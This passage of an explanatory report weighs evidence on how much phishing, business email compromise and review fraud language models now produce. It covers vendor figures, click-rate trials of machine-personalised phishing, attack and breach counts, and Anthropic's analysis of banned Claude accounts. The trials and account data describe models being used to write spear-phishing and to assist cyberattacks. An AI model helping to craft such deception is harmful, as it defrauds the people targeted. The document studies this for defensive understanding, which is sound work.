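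The published series stops in April 2025, twenty months before the end of 2026, and language models have improved a great deal since. Barracuda (2026) was still highlighting the April 2025 result in February 2026. According to the company's next annual report, as summarised in SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*, AI-driven deception is increasing both the volume and the effectiveness of attacks. The machine-written share could stay flat even if both rose. The 51% is best treated as an out-of-date minimum for one company's spam. The share has probably not fallen since, but this is an expectation, not a measurement.

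### Where the higher figures come from

Security companies often quote much larger shares for phishing. One of the most repeated figures is that AI generates 83% of phishing emails. Kaseya, which sells software to IT departments, used it in an annual email security report that called 2025 an "inflection point". According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, Kaseya took the figure from other "industry research" and did not count the emails itself, so its report does not add a second measurement.

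The meaning of such a number depends heavily on what the researchers counted as AI. A fraudster can use a model to write an email, translate it or correct its spelling, or to code the fake login page that a human-written email links to. KnowBe4, which sells security training, describes in *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* a campaign with traces of a language model at every stage, from the body of the email to the source code of the phishing page. An analyst who counts campaigns with a trace of AI at any stage will get a higher share than one who counts only machine-written emails, and both could report the result as "AI-powered phishing".

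If models wrote 300 of 1,000 phishing emails, and people wrote another 530 that linked to a web page built with an AI tool, 83% of the emails would involve AI but only 30% would be machine-written. A figure of 83% for phishing therefore need not contradict one of 14% for business email compromise, even before allowing for the difference between the two kinds of attack, though this example does not explain Kaseya's figure. To compare the two figures, a reader would need to know how each was defined, how the emails were selected and the detector's error rates.

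Another popular claim is that AI phishing grew from 4% of "reported attacks" in 2023 to 56% in 2026. ScamVerify, a service that checks suspicious messages, publishes both figures in a table, calls the change a fourteenfold increase and lists SlashNext, an email security company, as the source. The table gives no sample size or detection method and doesn't identify who reported the attacks. The listing is weak evidence that SlashNext measured either share, and even weaker evidence that it measured both in the same way.

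If "reported" means reported by employees or customers, the 56% describes emails that got past a filter and that a person then found suspicious, whereas Barracuda's collection consists of emails that its security systems recognised. The two shares could differ widely in the same month at the same company. The reported share could also jump if a single large campaign reached many inboxes and many people reported it.

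SlashNext also produced a third number, from 2023, but it is a growth rate rather than a share. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about a chatbot that wastes scammers' time, cites it as a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails, enough to turn 1,000 emails into 13,650. Models could have written nearly all of the additional emails or none of them, because the count doesn't separate emails written by models from the rest. The link to AI comes from the timing and from headlines such as the one the paper cites, "Report links ChatGPT to 1265% rise in phishing emails".

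The high figures can't be used to correct or update the estimate by Hao and colleagues, because two or three companies have repeated them in marketing without describing how they were measured. Hao and colleagues describe how they calibrated their detectors and what collection they used. The high figures could still be right, since phishing may well contain more machine-written text than business email compromise does, and all these shares have probably grown since April 2025.

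### Sloppy campaigns

Prevalence does not measure the quality of machine-written emails. *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), a review published on 4 December by Barracuda's competitor Proofpoint, contrasts warnings that language models make attackers better at deception and email campaigns with a reality it calls "much sloppier".

Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at Proofpoint, had argued much the same at a conference in Dublin three weeks earlier. She called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", but accepted that it lets them work faster and on a larger scale (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

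Larson's main example from email was a group that Proofpoint tracks as TA4903, which specialises in phishing and business email compromise. It used to impersonate US government bodies with sophisticated lures, but she said the quality has dropped since it adopted AI tools. The text of an email often does not match its subject line or attachment, and sometimes there is no text. The group now makes most of its phishing websites with AI coding tools, and the sites are so similar in colour and layout that targets can spot them more easily.

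Larson suggested that good grammar can count against a fraudster, because real colleagues make spelling mistakes and an overly polished email may look odd. Barracuda's researchers had interpreted the same polish as an advantage. Describing the emails can't settle which view is right, because that depends on how recipients react to them.

TA4903 is a useful documented case because Proofpoint followed the group before and after it changed its tools. It does not show what proportion of machine-written campaigns are sloppy, and there is a strong reason to expect sloppy ones to dominate the known cases. An analyst can easily tell that AI was involved when an email has the wrong body or a website has the standard look of a coding tool. A fraudster who uses a model carefully leaves fewer signs, so the analyst may attribute the work to a human.

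In October 2026, a month before Larson's talk, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented a contrasting account from Proofpoint, of AI-crafted phishing and business email compromise that evades familiar warning signs, along with the company's approach to detecting it. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since some campaigns can be clumsy while others are hard to detect. Larson's scepticism is somewhat more credible, though, because it rather weakens the case for a product that the October account helps to sell. Proofpoint had expressed similar scepticism in an earlier statement, reproduced in Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, which said that machine-written emails had had "little impact" and that the tools that mattered were those that build fake websites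 in minutes.

The Barracuda study is consistent with the charge of sloppiness, because its researchers measured formality and grammar, and an email can score well on both while having nothing to do with its attachment. A text detector also cannot score an email with an empty body. The two companies largely agree about tactics. Barracuda's researchers found the same urgency in machine-written emails as in human ones, and Larson told her audience that defenders' priorities had not changed.

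## Do machine-written phishing emails fool more people?

Several teams have tested machine-written phishing by sending people harmless versions and counting how many clicked the link. These trials do not measure how often criminals use language models to write phishing emails.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of phishing emails personalised by language models, with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as recipients. About 3.9% clicked the link in a generic email, 10.0% in an email personalised by language models, and 24.2% in one personalised by a human expert. The emails personalised by language models cost about $0.03 each.

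### How the Braunschweig trial worked

The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of the employees, and most of these people received a personalised email. They found no usable information about the other 3,731 employees, so those people could only receive a generic email.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks as a share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
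| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a language model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The published 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, the basis for the other published rates, it is 10.4%.

For the machine-personalised emails, a program searched the web for each address. Language models then condensed the results into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented academic contacts, and wrote the message. The researchers ran openly downloadable models on their own hardware, which kept the employees' data private and imitated a criminal who does not want an AI company to see the requests. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which was small even at the time of the trial.

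A senior researcher wrote the 100 human-personalised emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The human-written generic email was a password notice modelled on the university's earlier phishing exercises. The machine-written generic email invited staff to take part in a survey, and the researchers chose it from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The trial was part of phishing training that the university already required for its staff. Data protection officers and the elected staff council approved it. A week before the first email, employees learned that an exercise was coming, but not when. The researchers read every personalised email in advance and removed four. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise. Nobody could opt out, because handling withdrawals would have required storing names with clicks, and the council insisted on anonymity.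 The researchers have not published their code.

### What raised the click rate

Machine wording alone made no visible difference to click rates. The two generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% and 4.1% of recipients, a gap well within the sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points. This is a weak test of wording because the human-written email asked people to deal with a password, while the machine-written one asked them to fill in a survey. Employees may also have recognised the password notice from earlier exercises, which would have reduced clicks on the human-written email.

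Personalisation clearly raised clicks, but by less than the headline figure. Czybik and colleagues report that personalised emails drew 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. They divided the 10.8% click rate for all personalised emails, including those by the human expert, by the 3.9% for all generic emails. With only the machine-personalised emails, the ratio is 2.6. In *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, announces emails "three times as effective" and then gives a factor of 2.4, which matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%.

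All these ratios compare different kinds of people. Most recipients of generic emails were employees with no public information, who were less likely to click on anything. Some may hardly have used their accounts. The researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 clicked, or just under 6%. Compared with this group, personalisation by language models raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (margin of error roughly 1.25 to 2.5), so "nearly doubled" is a fairer summary than "almost tripled".

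Even the factor of 1.8 reflects more than the effect of personal details. The personalised emails came from a plausible academic contact and typically offered something like a conference invitation or a collaboration, while the generic ones concerned a password or a survey. To isolate the effect of the details, the researchers would have needed to send some people the same conference invitation without them.

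Machine-personalised emails did not work better when the models had more information about the recipient. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email, compared with 12.4% of the rest. Generic emails did almost as well in the same third, at 5.5%, although that figure is based on only ten clicks. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and included fewer concrete details in the email. People with a large web presence may also be more wary, since they probably receive more unsolicited invitations.

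The human expert's lead is large but imprecisely measured. With 24 clicks on 99 emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, still well above the models' 10.4%. That range does not account for differences between writers, because one person wrote all 100 emails. Czybik and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for what better models could achieve, but there is no reason they could not outperform seven minutes of one researcher's work.

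The researchers also argue that 10% is a lower bound for real attacks, because the employees had been trained and warned, and the models were weak. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. Models have improved a lot since then, so this argument is fairly strong. But the 10% could be too high, because the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. When the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one, but they acknowledge that it could have blocked the campaign after learning the recurring sender names.

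### Earlier trials

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 112 people recruited in and around universities. Each participant received an email offering a Starbucks gift card. Between 30% and 44% clicked if GPT-4 had written the email, and between 69% and 79% if people had written it using a published set of rules for deceptive emails. The lower figure in each range counts everyone in the group, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey.

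*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, much larger trial with about 9,000 staff and student workers at a big public university. It tested lateral phishing, which comes from the hijacked account of someone inside the organisation. Emails written by language models worked as well as those written by communications professionals. They worked better when the pretext was a current event at the university, and about equally well when the sender appeared to be the recipient's supervisor.

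Weinz and three co-authors (2025) sent generic phishing emails to 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, more than 30% of recipients clicked in some organisations, mainly smaller companies, and machine-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.

In the same year, Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who led the gift-card study, sent nine chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. About 11% clicked. The test showed that chatbots will write scams that work on some older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it could not show whether chatbot scams work better than human ones.

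By the end of 2024, before the Reuters test, Heiding had also run a trial that automated the research on each target as well as the writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. Their tool searched the web for information about each person and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when people could correct the tool's work and 12% for an adapted piece of ordinary spam.

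| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 112 recruits | GPT-4, human rules, both combined, or an old phishing email | 30–44%, 69–79%, 43–81% and 19–28% clicked |
| Bethany and colleagues | About 9,000 university workers | Language models or communications professionals | Equally effective overall |
| Weinz and co-authors | 36,699 people in organisations | Machine-written or traditional phishing | Over 30% clicked in places; machine-written emails sometimes ahead |
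| Reuters and Heiding | 108 older volunteers | Chatbot emails only | About 11% clicked |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 recruits | Automated tool, human experts, tool with human help, or adapted spam | 54%, 54%, 56% and 12% clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Personalised by models, personalised by a person, or generic | 10.0%, 24.2% and 3.9% clicked |

Click rates vary widely, mostly because the trials were designed differently. Heiding's recruits were looking out for attractive offers, because they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and expected a $5 reward. In the 2023 trial, a footer stated that the email came from a research study and not from Starbucks, and anyone who did not click received the offer again three days later. The employees in Braunschweig, by contrast, had instructions to delete anything suspicious.

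The pretext matters too, since a gift card or a place on a famous professor's project appeals to more people than another password notice. The method of counting also matters. Most trials report the share of emails that drew a click, but a company can also count everyone who clicked at least once in a year of repeated tests. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, from Pistachio, which sells phishing training, reports that the share of people who clicked at least once in a year ranged from 26% in one department to 41% in another.

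Comparisons between trials are therefore unreliable even when the same team ran both. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the first version of the 101-person study, presents its results as a significant improvement on the previous year's. But in 2023 GPT-4 wrote one offer for everybody, while the later tool wrote a different email for each person. The rate for human-written emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%. Human experts presumably did not get worse at phishing in a year, so the change in pretext and participants must have had a large effect.

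Comparisons within a trial are more informative, and they provide little evidence that machine-written emails fool more people than human-written emails of the same kind. Generic emails by models and by people did about equally well in the two university trials. With personalised emails, the models matched human experts in Heiding's small trial but fell well behind a human expert in the Braunschweig trial. In groups of about 25, however, equal results are compatible with a true difference of up to 27 percentage points in either direction. There is firmer evidence that personalisation works and that a language model can personalise thousands of emails for a few cents each.

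Personalised phishing worked long before language models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which information from the target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. With language models, an attacker no longer has to do the research and writing by hand.

### The origin of Microsoft's 54%

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard ones. Microsoft runs email for many organisations, so readers could easily assume it measured these rates among its customers.

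The figures almost certainly come from Heiding's trial, because the same pair appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, published in December 2024, ten months before Microsoft's report. If so, the 54% is based on 13 or 14 clicks and the 12% on about three. With sampling error alone, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

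A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out the human experts, whose emails also reached 54%. The trial found that personalised emails were four and a half times as effective as adapted spam, whether a model or a person had written them. Without the experts' result, readers are likely to attribute that difference to AI.

The figures have since moved further from their source, an experiment on 101 recruits. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on machine-written phishing, attributes them to industry reports and describes them as the click rates of "AI-enabled phishing operations" and "traditional campaigns", as though they came from attacks by criminals.

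### Hoxhunt's contest between AI and people

Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, compared an AI agent with human red teams (specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences). The company says the agent was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025.

These figures are relative, so the absolute difference can be small. If the human-written emails fooled 4% of recipients, emails that were 24% more effective would fool about 5%. That increase would still help an attacker who sends thousands of emails, but it is much smaller than the gap between 12% and 54%.

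Hoxhunt's *2026 Phishing Trends Report*, by Baker and Cartier, draws on more than 50 million data points from over 4 million users. That is enough data to make sampling error negligible, but the result also depends on whether the agent and the humans had the same information about their targets, how much time the humans spent on each email, and who chose the emails that went out. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells training against the threat it describes, and Baker is its director of content marketing.

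A human expert did more than twice as well as the models in the Braunschweig trial, but this does not refute the claim, because those models were small and general-purpose, whereas Hoxhunt had been developing its agent for two years. The best AI systems plausibly have a modest lead over people, especially with the models of late 2026. Still, a company's contest between its own product and human competitors is weaker evidence than a published trial with known groups and methods.

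### Why a click is not a theft

Clicks are easy to record, but they come early in a fraud. The victim still has to type in a password or approve a payment. A thief who gets a password then has to use it before someone changes it, get past any second login check, and find something worth stealing.

Some studies don't even measure clicks. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), researchers showed people simulated phishing messages, told them what they were looking at, and asked what they would do. The researchers caution that people may not act as they say they would. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated about 18,000 phishing emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users and had people rate examples, but never sent any to their targets. The raters found them more convincing and less suspicious than real phishing emails. These ratings are evidence of the quality of the writing, but only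 indirect evidence of how many people would fall for it.

Security companies that run phishing exercises record what people do after they click. Fortra, one of these companies, analysed 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. According to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% clicked and 1.99% entered a password, or a little over a third of those who clicked.

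The share who lose money may be much smaller. Fortra's figures imply that about 37% of people who click give up their passwords. Bethany and colleagues cite a study by Oest and others of real phishing campaigns, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake websites gave up their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The two groups are too different for an exact comparison.

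Clicks and stolen passwords do not rise and fall together. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis by Pistachio, a company that sent 2.47 million simulated attacks in a year. The findings come from a subset covering 648 organisations and 123,692 users, 1.57% of whom gave away their login details on their first test.

The tests became harder over the first six months, and both clicks and leaked passwords rose. By the end of the year, clicks had fallen by 27% and leaks by 41% from their six-month levels, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*. Leaks per click therefore fell by about a fifth, an improvement that tracking clicks alone would have missed. Part of that drop may reflect a change in who took the tests, because the organisations and users at each stage overlapped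 but were not identical.

Recipients can also stop an attack that has already fooled a colleague, because one early report may let a security team delete the message from every other inbox. By the end of the year, Pistachio's users were reporting suspicious emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked on them. Trials with individual recruits, like Heiding's, don't measure this defence because the participants share no security team.

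The Braunschweig experiment can't show how many people would have given up their passwords, because Czybik and colleagues recorded only clicks and the page behind the link revealed the exercise at once. Someone who clicks on a password notice already expects to enter a password, but someone who clicks on a conference invitation may just want to see the programme and may leave when the page asks for a login. Personalised emails could therefore nearly double the number of clicks while increasing the number of stolen passwords by less.

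A few of the people who clicked also answered a survey. The 19 who rated the machine-personalised emails leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong, and the strongest motive they gave was curiosity. They answered after learning that the email was a test, so hindsight may have influenced their answers. Anyone who did click out of suspicious curiosity might have stopped before handing over any information. Bethany and colleagues came closer to measuring theft, because they recorded who typed in login details as well as who clicked. Student workers did both more often than any other group.

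## Have phishing and scam losses grown because of language models?

Counts of real attacks, records of break-ins and reports of stolen money do not so far suggest that language models have had a large effect. These sources are better evidence of whether criminals now succeed more often than trials with volunteers and employees, which cannot show this. Phishing attacks grew more than fivefold in the two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared, and there were slightly fewer in spring 2026 than in spring 2022. Phishing also accounts for roughly the same share of corporate data breaches as it did a few years ago. The effect on losses is much less certain, because victims seldom know how the fraudster wrote the message.

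### The number of phishing attacks

The longest series comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that has collected phishing reports from its members and the public since 2003. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks for that quarter, 10% more than in the previous quarter. June had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023, which had 597,789.

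These figures suggest a surge that does not appear in the longer series. The table shows selected quarters, with figures for 2020 and 2022 from Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks*, those from 2023 to mid-2025 from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025), and those for late 2025 from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026).

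| Quarter | Phishing attacks |
|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 230,554 |
| April–June 2022 | 1,097,811 |
| July–September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| April–June 2023 | 1.28 million |
| July–September 2024 | 932,923 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| July–September 2025 | 892,494 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

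APWG counted 3% fewer phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026 than in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Even June 2026 had slightly fewer attacks than August 2022, which had 430,141. APWG calls the latest quarter the highest since the third quarter of 2025, but this looks like a mistake, because its own figures show that the last higher quarter was the second of 2025. APWG (2026) reported 3.8 million attacks for 2025, up slightly from 3.76 million in 2024. The four quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3.88 million, which would still be growth of only 3%.

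The count peaked in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, then fell while language models became better, cheaper and far more widely used. If models had caused the peak, the count should have kept rising.

APWG counts each phishing website as one attack, however many emails link to it. One fake site may have thousands of customised links leading to it, which APWG groups by the part of the address they share. A fraudster who uses a model to write 100,000 different emails linking to the same fake bank site therefore adds one attack to the total. The series would miss most of the effect of machine-written emails. It should better reflect the effect of AI tools that build websites, which Proofpoint says the phishing group TA4903 now uses for most of its sites. The lack of growth since 2022 is therefore some evidence against a flood of AI-built phishing sites, but little evidence of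 how many emails criminals send.

Problems with reporting weaken even that conclusion. Email systems sometimes recognise a phishing email as harmful and stop users from forwarding it to APWG. If these systems have become better at this, APWG receives reports of a smaller share of attacks than it used to. For example, if the number of attacks rose by 25% while the share reported fell by a fifth, APWG's count would not change. The share reported would have to fall by two thirds to hide a tripling of attacks, which is possible but a lot to assume.

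APWG also counts phishing email campaigns, which it distinguishes by subject line. Language models should affect this count more, since a model can easily write a thousand different subject lines for the same email. The count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the spring. Blocked reports or a few very large campaigns are much more likely to explain this swing than a change in criminals' use of language models, and either could also produce a rise that looks like an effect of AI.

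Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) puts phishing at 1.96 million attacks a year, about half of APWG's total for 2025, and finds a 182% increase since 2021. That increase includes growth from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much came afterwards. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 1,028,332 attacks between February and April 2026, which is close to APWG's figure for the first quarter. The phishing reports the Center collected rose by 43% over the next three months, to about 2.2 million. Several reports can concern the same attack, so attacks may not have risen by as much, but the rise is consistent with the high phishing activity APWG recorded in June.

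### Breaches that begin with phishing

Counts of attacks include failed ones, but an annual study of security incidents by Verizon, an American telecommunications company, reports breaches separately. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. The cases come from Verizon's own investigators, police forces, insurers, security firms and public disclosures.

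Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* cites a partner's finding that machine-written text in malicious emails had doubled over two years. According to DomainTools, a security company, it rose from around 5% of these emails to 10%. In the same edition, attackers got in through phishing in about 15% of breaches, much as before.

The news site CIO Dive reported this as a doubling within one year. Verizon found that phishing's share of all breaches was stable. CIO Dive called this a stable "rate of successful phishing breaches", but it is not the proportion of phishing attempts that succeed. If every kind of breach doubled, phishing would cause twice as many breaches and its share would still be 15%. Chris Novak, a Verizon vice president, told CIO Dive that criminals were gradually adopting AI tools but "their impact on breach outcomes remains limited".

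The 2025 edition's data cannot show whether machine-written phishing works better, because phishing's share of breaches was almost bound to stay stable after such a small increase in machine-written email. Suppose a machine-written email is twice as likely to cause a breach as a human-written one. If models go from writing 5% of phishing emails to writing 10%, and nothing else changes, phishing breaches rise by about 5%, and phishing's share of all breaches rises from 15% to 15.6%. That increase is too small to detect, because sampling error alone is about 0.7 percentage points with roughly 10,000 breaches.

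Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides a somewhat harder test because it covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, when models had had more time to spread. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches. If models had gone from writing none of the phishing emails to writing half, and their emails were twice as likely to succeed as those written by people, the share should have risen from 15% to about 21%. The 16% figure therefore counts against the idea that models write most phishing emails and write them far better than people do. It is compatible with widespread use and a small advantage, which would also fit the trials of generic phishing emails, where machine wording made little difference to the number of clicks.

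Verizon concludes that AI assistance may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. It suggests that a model can help less experienced groups write better English, but that better English isn't enough to fool more people.

Phishing's share of breaches could also have stayed flat because two changes cancelled out. Companies may have improved their filters and login checks just as phishing emails improved, in which case models did help attackers and victims would have been better off without them. The share also depends on how common other methods are. Between the two editions, the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%, while the share that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%. A third of that drop is due to a new category for pretexting, without which the figure would have been 16%. The rest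 is hard to interpret because investigators sometimes cannot tell where a stolen password came from, and some will have come from phishing that nobody noticed.

 

The number of phishing breaches in Verizon's data more than doubled, from about 1,500 in the 2025 calculation (15% of 9,891 breaches) to about 3,200 in the next one (16% of 19,905). But Verizon had recruited more contributors and begun collecting public cases in bulk, so the increase mostly reflects broader data collection.

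Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that phishing is again the most common way for attackers to gain initial access in cases handled by Talos, Cisco's security research arm. This is weak evidence that phishing has grown, because phishing can also move up the ranking when a rival method declines. Although the headline also mentions AI, Talos would have to show that models wrote the emails in the successful attacks and that human-written emails would have failed before phishing's return could be attributed to AI.

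### What banned Claude users wanted

For its 2026 edition, Verizon also obtained data from Anthropic on criminals' use of Claude. Anthropic then published its own longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

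Verizon's version covers 793 users and Anthropic's covers 832, because Anthropic gave Verizon eleven months of data and added a twelfth for its own analysis. Since both use Anthropic's data, they are not independent measurements.

Phishing was the most common method of gaining entry to a system that these users sought help with. According to Verizon, it made up 44% of the 837 recorded uses of AI for gaining entry, ahead of exploiting software flaws at 32%. That is about 370 uses, while Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 uses of all techniques. Far more of the users wanted help with code. Two thirds had worked on malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

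Phishing made up 44% of AI-assisted entry techniques and 16% of breaches, but this gap doesn't show that AI-assisted phishing usually fails. The 44% is based on requests to Claude, and some users may never have sent the emails they asked for. The 16% comes from Verizon, and criminals other than these users attacked most of the victims in its data.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of banned users who sought help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while techniques for exploring a network after breaking in became more common. Guru and colleagues do not make clear whether they mean per cent or percentage points. If the share had started at 20%, it would have fallen to 18.3% on the first reading and 11.4% on the second.

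Neither version of the fall shows that criminals were phishing less with AI. They may have moved to another company's model, or to one they could run on their own computers. Anthropic may also have become better at catching network intruders, which would lower the share of phishers among the accounts it banned. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may partly explain another change they found, a rise from 33% to 56% in the share of users they rated medium risk or higher.

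The way the researchers chose the accounts makes it even harder to generalise. Anthropic says the 832 were a subset of the accounts it banned in the period, selected because they contained enough detail for a thorough assessment. An account used only to write one fake bank email would probably not have contained enough. The study also covers only people who broke Anthropic's rules on cyberattacks, so it may leave out romance fraudsters and other scammers who don't hack their victims' computers.

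Nobody knows how many criminals were active in the same year or how many of them used any language model, so the 832 accounts can't be used to estimate how common language model use was among criminals overall. The accounts are good evidence that hundreds of people sought Claude's help with cyberattacks, and of what those people asked for.

Verizon relies heavily on this data for its overall judgement that the main effect of AI is "currently operational", meaning that attackers use models to speed up and scale up methods that defenders already know. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the typical user sought help with about 15 techniques, most of which dozens of existing hacking tools could perform, and fewer than 2.5% of the recorded uses involved a rare technique. Verizon warned that progress in AI could make this assessment obsolete by the time it was published.

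### Money lost to fraud

Business email compromise has the best loss figures of any kind of email fraud, because companies that have wired money to a criminal have a strong reason to tell the police. APWG cites more than $3 billion in losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, and adds that many losses go unreported.

Verizon's 2025 edition, also citing the FBI, states that fraudsters obtained more than $6.3 billion this way in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, so the apparent halving of losses within a year should not be treated as a trend.

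Verizon's 2025 edition also has more useful figures: about 19,000 complaints for 2024, similar to each of the previous two years, and a median loss that had settled at around $50,000. Over the same period, the machine-written share of these emails rose, reaching at least 14% by April 2025 in Barracuda's data. If models had made this fraud much easier or more lucrative, complaints or typical losses should have risen. A moderate effect could still be hidden, since many victims never complain.

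Losses from frauds that involve a language model can be much larger than the losses the model causes. Suppose that 14% of the successful frauds behind the $3 billion in losses used machine-written emails and earned as much, on average, as the others. About $420 million of the losses would then involve a model. But most of the fraudsters would presumably have written the emails themselves without one. If the model made each fraud 10% more likely to succeed, it would have caused about $38 million of the losses. The figure would be higher if the model also let them attempt more frauds by making emails quicker to write.

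Recent increases in attempted fraud may have little to do with writing. Fortra, which contributes to APWG's reports, saw 88% more attempts to obtain a wire transfer in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. The average sum requested rose by 45%, to $61,732. Fortra attributes much of the increase in attempts to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, with members in Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, with an invented email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the victim's bosses.

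A language model could write that exchange in seconds, but Fortra does not attribute the gang's success to one. It points to a vast network of bank accounts, mostly in the United States, that receive the money. Such accounts are difficult to obtain, and banks can close them. The number of frauds a gang like this can carry out may therefore depend more on its access to accounts than on how well it writes. If so, using a language model to write the messages would add little to the losses.

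Language models could matter most in fraud against private individuals, since a romance or investment scam may require months of friendly messages. Verizon acknowledges that its data doesn't cover this kind of fraud. In its 2025 edition, it notes that attackers were spending more time building familiarity with their victims, but considers the trend too old to be due entirely to AI.

APWG's contributors report growth in scams outside email. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, phishing by text message rose by 40% and phishing by phone call by 20%. ZeroFox, another security company, found a 571% increase in malicious activity in advertisements on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. APWG cautions that ZeroFox's figures are growth rates, not numbers of incidents.

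None of these contributors measured how many of the messages or adverts were machine-written. One of them, Crane Authentication, suggested that the state of the job market was causing a rise in scams in which fraudsters pose as recruiters.

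## How many online reviews are machine-written, and how many of those are fake?

Most published figures cover only machine-written reviews or only fake ones. The two groups overlap but are not the same, because a real customer may use a language model to write a review and a paid stranger may write a fake one by hand.

| | Reports a real customer's experience | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Ordinary honest review | Traditional fake, for instance by a paid stranger or the owner's cousin |
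| Machine-written | Honest review that a customer had a model write, translate or polish | Fake that a seller or a rival had a model write |

Software that detects machine-written text counts honest and fake reviews together. Platforms' published totals of removed fake reviews include both human-written and machine-written ones. Hardly anyone has measured the abuse that people fear, which is fake reviews written by machines. The available studies suggest that models wrote a few per cent of the reviews on large sites between 2023 and 2025, but not how many of those were fake.

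### Measuring the machine-written share

The study with the best baseline is *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025). It covers Yelp reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants and Amazon reviews of cameras and related products, collected in autumn 2023. The researchers ran about 204,000 of the reviews through ZeroGPT, an online detector with an advertised false-positive rate of 1% to 2%. They could check that rate because many of the reviews were older than ChatGPT. The detector flagged about 1.5% of the Yelp reviews and 3% of the Amazon reviews from 2022, and nearly all of those flags were presumably mistakes.

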